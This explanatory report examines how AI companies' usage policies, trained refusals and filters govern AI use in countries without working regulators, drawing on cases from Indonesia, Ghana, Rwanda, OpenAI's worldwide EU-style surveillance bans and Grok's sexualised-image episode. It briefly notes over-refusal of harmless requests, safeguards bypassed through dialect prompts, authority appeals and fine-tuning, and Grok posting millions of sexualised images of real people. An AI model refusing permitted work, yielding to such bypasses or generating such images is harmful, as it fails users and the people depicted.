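# AI developers' usage policies and model defaults as de facto regulation where local governance is absent

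## How company rules reach countries without AI regulators

The companies that build large AI models decide much of what people can do with them. Each company writes a usage policy, a contractual list of what customers may not do with its models. It also trains the models to decline certain requests and sets the defaults, which are how a model or product behaves when nobody has changed its settings or instructions. In a country with its own AI rules and officials who apply them, the company's rules apply in addition to the law. In many other countries, the company's rules may be the only rules on AI that anyone applies. They then act as de facto regulation, governing conduct in practice although no public authority made them.

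Someone in Accra or Dhaka who signs up for a foreign chatbot must first accept the company's terms. The app may lack features that users in California have. Eventually the model refuses a request, and the user can rarely tell whether the refusal comes from a law, a contract clause or a side effect of training. Technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u made a related complaint on allAfrica (2026) about large technology companies that collect Africans' data. They wrote that most users neither read the companies' terms nor meaningfully consent to them, and that the companies are barely accountable to African regulators for how they collect the data.

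Company rules have the most to govern in middle-income countries, such as Indonesia, where many people use AI and the state struggles to enforce rules about it. In mid-2025, middle-income countries accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a think tank's announcement of its 135-country index, reports that 53% of the world's population has used generative AI. Neither figure measures use in countries without a regulator, and Brazil ranks eleventh for responsible AI governance in the index, which the Global Center on AI Governance produces. In the poorest countries, the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) found that adoption was still very limited. This is unsurprising,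 since only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 94% in high-income countries, according to figures from the UN's telecommunications agency cited in Danish's *AI and the Global South* (2026).

### Policies without enforcers

Countries now more often have an AI policy without the regulatory capacity to enforce it than no policy at all. Regulatory capacity means the staff, money, skills and legal powers a state needs to enforce a rule. More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By September 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance counted 73 of 135 countries with a national AI policy or equivalent, leaving 62 with none.

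*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026), by the former Bangladeshi civil servants Chowdhury and Das, describes this problem in Bangladesh. Early in 2026 the government released a national AI policy with seven proposed regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. But the country's major government databases cannot exchange data with each other. Chowdhury and Das expect the proposed National Data Governance Authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the ICT Division, most of them with no background in machine learning. The European Union's AI Office has around 140 staff, and even in the EU only eight of 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies by an August 2025 deadline.

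Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy covers five sectors and runs to 2045, but the ethics council it called for did not exist in April 2026, when Chowdhury and Das wrote. In 2024, the country's National Data Centre had a major breach while police were getting facial recognition without any legal framework for it.

Ghana's AI strategy has advanced since then, though not obviously towards enforcement. The government first presented the strategy in October 2023, and the cabinet approved it in February 2026. President John Mahama launched it that April, according to NewsGhana's *Ghana's AI Strategy Needs Clean Business Data First*. The Responsible AI Office it promised did not yet exist. In July the communications ministry responded to doubts about implementation by committing to a ten-year delivery framework with annual milestones, according to B&FT's *Nat'l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026).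 B&FT's *Africa is building its digital backbone* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget then proposed US$300 million over two years for a National AI Centre and better rural mobile networks. This would be a substantial investment in building and using AI, but it does not show that anyone in Accra can yet investigate a breach of an AI rule.

The usual funding figures for Rwanda's AI policy come from May 2023, when The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported that the new policy would need US$76.5 million over five years, of which at least US$1.2 million was funded or budgeted. Chowdhury and Das present the two sums as a funding gap, but the smaller one dates from the policy's first weeks and excludes any money Rwanda has raised since.

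*The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, recommended a Responsible AI Office within the first year, but three years later the office had not opened. It was meant to coordinate ministries and champion responsible AI, so it would hardly have been a regulator even if it had opened on time. In June 2026 the cabinet instead approved a National AI Agency, whose tasks include governance, innovation, adoption and investment. *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (Nkurunziza, 2026) noted that the agency's structure and timetable were not yet public. By late October it had senior officials for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026).

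South Africa's government published a draft AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April, according to Whitehead's *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (2026). Journalists at News24 had found that several of the academic journals in its references were fictitious, ITWeb reported, and the minister made the withdrawal formal in June. The withdrawn draft had proposed several watchdogs, including a dedicated AI commission, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

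Cross-country indices show the same pattern, but their numbers call for some caution. The AGILE Index scores 40 countries on AI governance. Drawing on it, the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) reported that middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 percentage points in their capacity to put regulation into practice, a figure Chowdhury and Das repeat. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives average scores for governance instruments (strategies, legislation, participation in international bodies) of 58 for high-income countries and 38 for the rest, a gap of 20 points. Both figures may be right, since writing a strategy is far easier than staffing an inspectorate. The 20-point gap is safer to quote because it comes directly from the published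 averages. Still, all 40 countries have a national strategy, and the index's compilers, who work at Chinese institutes, rank China first. The Global Center's index scores Nigeria above China, and few people would take that as a ranking of enforcement power.

The Global Center found that 78% of the framework cases it recorded in the Global South are non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. Where a framework was active, it found evidence of implementation in 45% of Global South cases and 55% of cases worldwide. Of 170 African cases, only 21% are legally enforceable. Even binding laws often lack enforcement. Yilma and Mutung'u point out that many African countries have data protection acts but have not set up the oversight bodies or have left them without the resources to act.

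Limited capacity also makes a government a weaker buyer of AI. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* reports that many governments struggle to recruit and keep people who understand AI, and so depend more on outside vendors whose systems they are poorly placed to check. Vendors sometimes help write the public rules too. Chowdhury and Das cite reporting that Google committed US$2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, which drew on a Google report recommending that the country adopt cloud computing first.

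### The layers of company control

A company's rules reach a user through six layers, and people outside the company can alter some of them far more easily than others.

| Layer | Who sets it | Can a user change it? | Can a business customer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries served | The developer, within export and sanctions law | No | No |
| Contract | The developer; a business building on the model adds its own terms | No | Sometimes, by negotiation |
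| Trained behaviour | The developer | A little, through instructions | More, through standing instructions and, where the developer offers it, further training |
| Filters | The developer, sometimes also a cloud provider | No | It can add filters; removing the developer's needs permission |
| Product settings | Whoever runs the app | Only those the app exposes | Yes, in its own app |
| Account suspension | The developer, or whoever runs the app | No, though some companies hear appeals | No, though it may be able to remedy the breach |

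A company's list of supported countries determines whether people in a country may use its models at all. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on its Claude models, make this list part of the contract. Customers and their users may use the service only in line with the company's "Supported Regions Policy". A separate clause forbids customers from providing access where US export or sanctions law prohibits it. The US government decides which countries sanctions cover, and Anthropic decides whether to serve the others.

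Anthropic's usage policy binds a customer because the contract terms incorporate it, and the customer must cooperate when Anthropic asks for information to verify its identity and its use of the service. A business in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK contracts with an Irish company under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin. A business in Ghana or Bangladesh contracts with the US company under California law, with disputes heard in English by a single arbitrator in San Francisco. Neither business can join a class action, so far as the law allows such a waiver, and for most claims damages are capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic can rewrite the terms with 30 days' notice, yet both sides agree that neither counts as the drafter, which matters because courts in many places read ambiguous wording against whoever wrote it. Consumers accept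 a separate contract. Klyman (2024) observed in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that large corporate customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but individuals cannot.

A person can break a contract and deal with the consequences later, but a model's trained refusal stops the act itself. Klyman separates the usage policy, which applies to what users do, from the model behaviour policy, which applies to what the model does. Developers build the model behaviour policy into the model in stages. They may remove some material from the training data, as OpenAI did with certain erotic content for GPT-4. They then train the model further on examples of requests to decline and on human judgments of which answers are better. A refusal that staff in San Francisco trained with American law or controversies in mind will also occur in Dhaka, unless someone does extra work to prevent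 it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long statements of how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively. Under both, a business customer can turn some defaults on or off by giving the model standing instructions, and the business's users can adjust less. Some limits are fixed for everyone. Training does not reliably enforce such rules. Klyman cites experiments in which researchers bypassed safeguards by writing prompts in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority, and others in which further training through the developer's own service removed safeguards.

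Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers and can block them. A developer can change a filter without retraining the model, so filters are a convenient way to apply a rule in only one country. A business that buys access to a model through a cloud provider is also subject to that provider's policy. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers. Anthropic's list of prohibitions matched each of the other six developers' lists on fewer than 60% of categories. Klyman found little evidence that cloud providers were building tools to enforce each developer's policy separately.

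Product settings determine which features an app offers, such as image generation, voice or memory of past conversations. Companies can turn off a feature only for users in certain countries, a practice called geoblocking. A business that builds its own app makes most of these choices itself. If a bank in Nairobi limits its assistant to questions about accounts, its customers cannot remove that limit, so the company that most directly sets their rules is Kenyan rather than Californian.

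Suspension is the last resort. Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to cut off all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but it accepts no liability for losses in the meantime. For a small clinic or school whose software runs on one model, suspension is a heavier penalty than most regulators in the region could impose.

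### What Klyman counted in 2024

Klyman's study remains a good guide to developers' usage policies in the industry's early years. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and listed 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited. Anthropic explicitly prohibited 69 of these uses, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi six. Disinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each appearing in 26 policies. Only 21 policies explicitly mentioned child sexual abuse material, nine mentioned political content and seven mentioned weapons.

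The length of a policy's list of prohibited uses is a poor guide to its strictness, because all 30 policies also banned content that breaks the law, which covers much that the shorter lists leave out. Where the state is weak, that clause on paper turns a national law that no official enforces into a contractual duty that a foreign company could enforce, if its staff knew the law and wanted to. Policies can also carry the law of a company's home country to users elsewhere. Baidu and DeepSeek, both Chinese, forbade users to generate content "subverting state power", in wording that Klyman traces to Chinese government requirements for AI services.

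None of the 30 developers had its headquarters in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. According to Klyman, developers wrote the policies without input from users or outside partners, and largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. Developers disclosed little about enforcement. Of 14 developers that had supplied material for transparency reports, eight disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven disclosed whether they gave users reasons for those decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

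The counts are out of date. Developers have replaced the models they covered (GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2), and companies often revise their lists. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and it has since rewritten its policies, which now apply several European prohibitions worldwide. Anthropic has renamed its acceptable use policy the Usage Policy. More significantly, more of the rules now appear in published statements of model behaviour, which a count of contractual prohibitions does not capture. The imbalance of power has changed less, and Anthropic's current business terms still let the company amend them.

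### Five tests for de facto regulation

Some rules in usage policies don't regulate anyone in practice. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model in the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". A robotics firm that downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers could ignore this rule with little chance of Meta finding out. A company rule counts here as de facto regulation in a given country when it passes five tests.

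1. There is a stated rule. The company has published it in its terms, its usage policy or its statement of model behaviour, so that people can know it before they act. A pattern of refusals that nobody wrote down can shape conduct just as much, but users cannot look it up or argue with it.
2. The company can detect breaches. It usually can when the model runs on its own servers, and usually cannot when people run a downloaded copy.
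3. A sanction follows. It may be a refusal, a blocked answer, a missing feature or a closed account. A policy that a company never enforces fails here, and Klyman suspected that some firms published theirs mainly as public relations.
4. The rule has wide reach. It binds a large share of the people in the country who use AI for the purpose in question, and they have no easy substitute with different rules.
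5. No working public alternative exists. No court, ministry or regulator in the country applies a rule of its own to the same conduct in practice.

A trained refusal can pass the second and third tests in a single step, because the model both identifies the forbidden request and withholds the answer. But the model also refuses some harmless requests, an error called over-refusal that penalizes people who broke no rule, and it answers forbidden requests from anyone who finds the right phrasing.

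The fifth test needs the most care because the answer can differ by subject within the same country. A state with no AI regulator may have a medical council that disciplines doctors, and public authorities can sometimes act against an AI product without any AI law. But a country with a detailed AI policy does not provide a public alternative if the office that should apply it has no staff. The test therefore looks at what officials do, not at whether a strategy has been published.

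If a company's rule passes all five tests, it has the effect of regulation. The tests don't show whether the rule is wise or whether the company has any right to make it. A rule could pass all five even if most people in the country would reject it.

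## European bans applied worldwide through OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI's usage policy has a short list of surveillance practices for which customers may "never" use its services. The list closely resembles Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI outright. The Act covers AI sold or used in the EU, but OpenAI's policy does not distinguish between countries, so its version of the bans also binds customers in Jakarta or Accra.

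The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Five of its clauses have direct counterparts in Article 5, whose text the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes online.

| Use | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | OpenAI's policy | How the contract compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public | Bans police use, with three exceptions | Bans use by anyone; the clause has no exceptions | Wider |
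| Facial recognition databases | Bans building them by untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV | Bans them unless the people in them consent | Wider |
| Social scoring | Bans scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | Bans evaluating or classifying people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data | Much wider |
| Predicting crime from profiling | Bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Bans predictions based solely on profiling or personal traits | Nearly the same |
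| Inferring emotions at work and school | Bans it, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans it, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons | Nearly the same |

Live biometric identification picks people out of a crowd by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database as they pass. European police may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law allowing it, and the police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if refused. OpenAI's clause has no such exceptions or procedures. It also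 covers shops and stadiums, whereas this part of Article 5 covers only law enforcement.

Neither ban on live identification covers identifying people in recorded footage. OpenAI's database clause could still prevent this, because people rarely consent to having their identity photos in a police gallery. Article 5's database clause would do so only if someone had built the gallery by scraping.

The social scoring clause is so broad that it is hard to know what it forbids. Its literal wording would stop a recruiter from asking ChatGPT which of two candidates seems more conscientious. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also cites the clause, though political campaigning has little to do with governments scoring their citizens. In practice, the clause's scope depends on the staff and software that enforce the policy.

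OpenAI's clauses on crime and emotions follow the Act much more closely, and have similar gaps. In both documents, the crime clause concerns predictions about individuals, so it doesn't cover software that predicts which streets will have burglaries. The emotion clauses leave out police interviews and border checks, although OpenAI's broad clause on classifying people might cover some of these.

OpenAI's policy is narrower than Article 5 in other ways. It binds only OpenAI's customers, whereas Article 5 applies to an AI system regardless of who built it. European police cannot negotiate private exceptions to Article 5, but OpenAI can exempt chosen partners from "certain restrictions", and the policy does not specify whether these include the "never" clauses.

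### Did OpenAI take the clauses from the Act?

OpenAI has not confirmed that it based these bans on the Act, so the link is an inference, and the best evidence for it is the wording. OpenAI uses the Act's technical term "real-time remote biometric identification", and its emotion clause, like the Act's, covers work and education and makes an exception for medical or safety reasons. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal commentary, lawmakers added the bans on facial recognition databases, emotion recognition and predictions about individual offenders after the European Commission's 2021 proposal. All three appear in OpenAI's list.

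The timing also fits, because OpenAI recorded an update to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 began to apply on 2 February. However, the changelog entry does not name any law or list the prohibitions that were clarified. All five clauses were in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) by October of that year.

OpenAI has come closest to explaining these clauses in a help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*. There, OpenAI lists the Act's original bans, tells customers not to use its services for any of them and refers them to the Usage Policies for more detail. It does not explain why it wrote the clauses or why they apply outside Europe.

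Companies also had their own reasons to avoid surveillance work. An older Anthropic policy prohibited facial recognition, predictive policing and social scoring in rather different words. OpenAI's October 2025 policy already prohibited non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added AI systems that produce such material to Article 5 only in July 2026, and the new bans have applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The Act is therefore a very likely source of the clauses on emotions and crime prediction, but it is less certain that the general idea that a model should not help to watch or score people came from it.

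### The Brussels effect and its critics

If OpenAI did copy the Act, its policy is an example of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Foreign governments may copy a European law, often to protect their trade with Europe, or companies that must obey the law in Europe may apply it everywhere because one set of rules is cheaper to run than many. OpenAI would be one of those companies, and the policy probably loses it little business, since live face matching is not a large part of what people want from ChatGPT.

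European bans can also spread through training. The recitals of the July 2026 regulation list refusal training and output filters among the safeguards providers could use to prevent illegal sexual images. If a developer trains a single model for all its markets to meet that standard, users in Jakarta will get the same refusals as users in Europe without any change to their contracts.

In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, Bhatti (2026) calls the effect "regulatory imperialism". Bhatti argues that countries adopt EU-style rules under economic pressure, without a say in them, and then bear compliance costs suited to much richer economies. The main example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets personal data move freely from the EU to another country if the European Commission decides that the country's protection is adequate. The EU supported Kenya's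 data protection bill and later presented it as a model, but as of January 2026 neither Kenya nor any other country in sub-Saharan Africa had an adequacy decision.

Bhatti's evidence of economic harm is weaker. For example, Bhatti attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output to restrictions on data flows between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR took effect only in 2018, so it can hardly have caused most of the fall.

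The charge of imperialism only partly fits OpenAI's clauses. OpenAI chose to apply the Article 5 bans in Indonesia without the EU asking it to, and no Indonesian official had to change a law to keep access to European markets. The clauses also cost local businesses much less than a full data protection regime would, and they may protect people whom no national law protects. But Bhatti's complaint about participation still applies, since Indonesians had no say in either Article 5 or OpenAI's policies.

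OpenAI also applied the bans worldwide without the institutions that make them workable in Europe. A French or German court could authorise a live search for an abducted child if national law allowed it. Police in Jakarta wanting to run the same search with OpenAI's models would need an exception from the company under its policy. The company would decide without a judge, and no parliament could change its rule.

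### What Anthropic and Google prohibit

Other large developers have not simply copied the same list. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially. Anthropic's and Google's current policies differ widely on surveillance.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter than OpenAI's on most police uses. It prohibits tracking people without their consent through their biometrics, movements or communications, whether live or from data collected earlier, so it also covers searches of recorded footage. It names facial recognition and predictive policing, and it bars customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or charge. Customers also may not use Claude to build or improve tools for prohibited surveillance, while OpenAI's list has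 no separate clause about building such tools.

Anthropic's ban on inferring emotions applies everywhere, not just at work and school, with the same medical and safety exceptions. Its social scoring clause is looser than OpenAI's because it prohibits only scoring people "without notification or their consent". Its clause on sorting people by biometric data lists the same sensitive traits as Article 5 in the same order, including trade union membership. An American company is unlikely to have arrived at that list independently.

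In the United States, the restrictions frustrated law enforcement agencies and annoyed the Trump administration, according to a 2025 Semafor report recounted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and has no list resembling Article 5. It prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which would cover a good deal of live face matching. But it prohibits using biometrics only when "legally-required consent" is missing, so this rule offers no protection in countries where no law requires consent. Google also allows exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, and a police force could easily argue that its own use qualifies. Google has to comply with Article 5 in Europe, but its policy shows that a company can do so without writing the European bans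 into its terms for the rest of the world.

### A police force with no facial recognition law

Chowdhury and Das reported that Indonesia's police acquired facial recognition without a legal framework, which makes the country a realistic place to test how much OpenAI's bans can do. Suppose a city police force there wants to match faces from street cameras against identity photos as people walk past, and a contractor proposes to build the system with OpenAI's models. The real Indonesian system may have nothing to do with OpenAI.

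OpenAI's contract forbids the project. The 2025 version of its services agreement already prohibited business customers from violating the company's policies or letting their users do so. Live matching in the street would break one of the "never" clauses, and a gallery of photos collected without consent another. On paper, the Indonesian force faces a stricter rule than a European force does.

The force could ask OpenAI for approval. Since 20 November 2026, customers have needed OpenAI's review and approval for any law enforcement purpose, while the October 2025 policy required it only for national security and intelligence. Read literally, the new rule applies even to a police station that wants ChatGPT to summarise burglary reports. Approval for police work in general would not necessarily lift the ban on live identification, so the force might need a separate exception.

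OpenAI's staff would judge the request against the company's July 2026 *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. These give priority to the United States and its allies, then consider a partner's democratic governance, respect for rights, oversight and "the strength of applicable legal and accountability frameworks". A force with no facial recognition law would do badly on the last criterion. Where legal frameworks are weak, the principles allow OpenAI either to decide that the law has to change before it provides its technology or to work with the agency to develop better safeguards. In the first case, a company in San Francisco would in effect be setting conditions for Indonesian legislation.

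The principles' definition of mass domestic surveillance is also hard to apply where no law says who can authorise it. OpenAI will not support "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. In Europe it is fairly clear who can authorise live identification, but in a country without a law on the subject, a police chief's signature might count as authorisation, or nothing might. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of case law, but it promises only to share the lessons within the company and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles, so a police force in Jakarta could not look up how OpenAI had treated a similar request from elsewhere.

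If the contractor went ahead without asking, OpenAI might not notice. It monitors its services for violations, and a stream of street images sent to its servers would be fairly conspicuous. But a competent contractor would probably match faces with specialised software, which converts each face into a set of numbers and compares that set with stored ones. The contractor might use OpenAI's models only to help write the code or draft reports about the matches, and much of that would look to OpenAI like ordinary programming and office work.

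Published enforcement figures do not show how often companies catch police forces or their suppliers violating usage policies. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. This shows that a developer can enforce its terms on a large scale, but not how many of those accounts, if any, belonged to police forces or their suppliers.

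If OpenAI did detect the project, it could cut off the contractor's access. Losing access would be inconvenient, but it is a weak penalty for unlawful surveillance. OpenAI could not order the police to delete the matches, release someone they had wrongly arrested or pay compensation. Customers who think OpenAI has wrongly enforced its policy against them can appeal, but a misidentified passer-by would have no contract with OpenAI and might never learn which company's model the police had used.

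The force could also buy a dedicated facial recognition product or run a downloadable model on its own computers. It might even be able to use OpenAI's models under different terms through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported that in May 2024 Microsoft banned all police in the United States from using that service for facial recognition. For police elsewhere, the ban covered live recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn and dashboard cameras, in uncontrolled settings. Under those terms, police abroad may therefore have had more freedom than American police to use facial recognition with fixed street cameras.

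OpenAI's usage policy bans live identification and sets a sanction for breaches, while Indonesia has no working public rule on the same conduct. But OpenAI can detect only some breaches, and the police have easy substitutes, so the ban fails the test of wide reach. It keeps OpenAI out of a line of business, but Indonesian police can still scan faces in the street with other tools.

The clauses may have more influence over ordinary customers, who are less likely to compare suppliers. For example, an employer in Jakarta who wants ChatGPT to judge from webcam pictures whether staff are unhappy has no specialist supplier and perhaps no budget for one. But the employer could switch to another general chatbot in a few minutes, and Google's policy has no specific clause on reading emotions at work.

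### Governments that can bargain

Governments that OpenAI regards as partners are in a much better position. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that it had set up special access to cyber defence tools for Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, and described a growing partnership with the United Kingdom. These arrangements do not permit face matching, but they show which governments already have a channel for negotiating with OpenAI. No government in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia was on the list. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirmed that customers kept any express permissions they had already negotiated when the policy changed.

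The most important negotiated agreement is with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may not use the company's models in classified systems to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

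The contract language that OpenAI published is more permissive than this summary suggests. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published passages, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date, and other passages refer only to "applicable law".

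On 2 March 2026, OpenAI announced additional wording against domestic surveillance, which prohibits the deliberate tracking of "U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The added wording does not protect an Indonesian living in Indonesia. For foreigners, the published terms rely mainly on American intelligence law and on directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

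The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof that the limits would hold. OpenAI maintains that its cloud deployment lets it verify compliance independently, but outsiders have to trust its account of what happens in a classified system. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* described it as puzzling that the deal succeeded when two of its three limits seemed to match the demands that had caused Anthropic's negotiations to fail.

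Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label that can restrict federal agencies and contractors from using its products. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the designation to 27 February 2026. OpenAI announced its own deal the same day. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked for the same terms to be offered to other developers.

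In August 2026, a federal court in California found that the Pentagon's February designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

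According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Developers need that same ability to enforce their usage policies. The Pentagon could treat it as a threat because the Pentagon has large contracts to offer and legal powers over an American supplier. Anthropic's current policy also lets the company tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. A police force in Jakarta can ask for an exception too, but if the company refuses, the force has little leverage beyond taking its business elsewhere.

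## Grok's sexualised images: blocked only where the law forbids them

Indonesia's government had more leverage over a developer in January 2026, when it blocked Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI had built into its social network, X. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok had publicly posted huge numbers of the resulting images. Four days after the Indonesian block, X announced that Grok would stop making some of these images everywhere and others only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The second group stayed available in countries with no law on the subject.

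### Nine days of images

Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter someone's photo, and it would post the result publicly. Requests rose sharply on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

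There are two main estimates of how many of these images were sexual. The Times reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find pictures of women and the other to detect sexual ones, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised, which implies a total of just over three million sexualised images of women, men and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

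The Center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it did not examine the prompts or original photos or establish whether the people pictured had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted. Some of the estimated three million images may therefore show adults who wanted the picture. The Times estimate doesn't measure consent either. But even a small fraction of either total would exceed the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023.

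Grok typically refused to generate nudes but agreed to put people in bikinis or lingerie, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The distinction mattered later, when X promised to follow local law, because many laws on intimate images were written with nudity in mind.

### The paywall and the blocks

On 8 January, X restricted image creation through the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. X said this would make it easier to hold people who abused the tool accountable. Virginia, which sued Musk's companies in November, argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026).

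Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Indonesian officials said Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on real photos of Indonesian residents. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2026).

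Malaysia's communications regulator first sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January, but the regulator said in a statement carried by Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, that both replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad images and ignored the risks in the tool's design. Bernama (2026) reported on 13 January that the communications minister had called the replies unsatisfactory and ordered a restriction on Grok but not on the rest of X.

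Indonesia did not need an AI regulator to block Grok. It still lacked the ethics council planned in its 2020 AI strategy, but its communications ministry could block websites and already had X on its register of online services. A state with little regulatory capacity can block a service quickly, but the measure is crude, because Indonesians who used Grok for homework or translation lost access too.

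### Two rules in one statement

X's safety team announced its new restrictions on 14 January, two days after Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation and the same day California's attorney general announced another. This timing makes it impossible to say how much the Southeast Asian blocks contributed to the decision. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the statement's two rules, which differ in where they apply.

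| | Editing rule | Generation rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it bars | Editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing | Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing |
| Where | Everywhere, for free and paying users | Only where such images are illegal |
| Products named | The Grok account on X | The Grok account and the Grok chatbot inside X |
| Grok's own website and app | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

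Some early reports conflated the rules. For example, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) described the ban on editing as if it also depended on local law.

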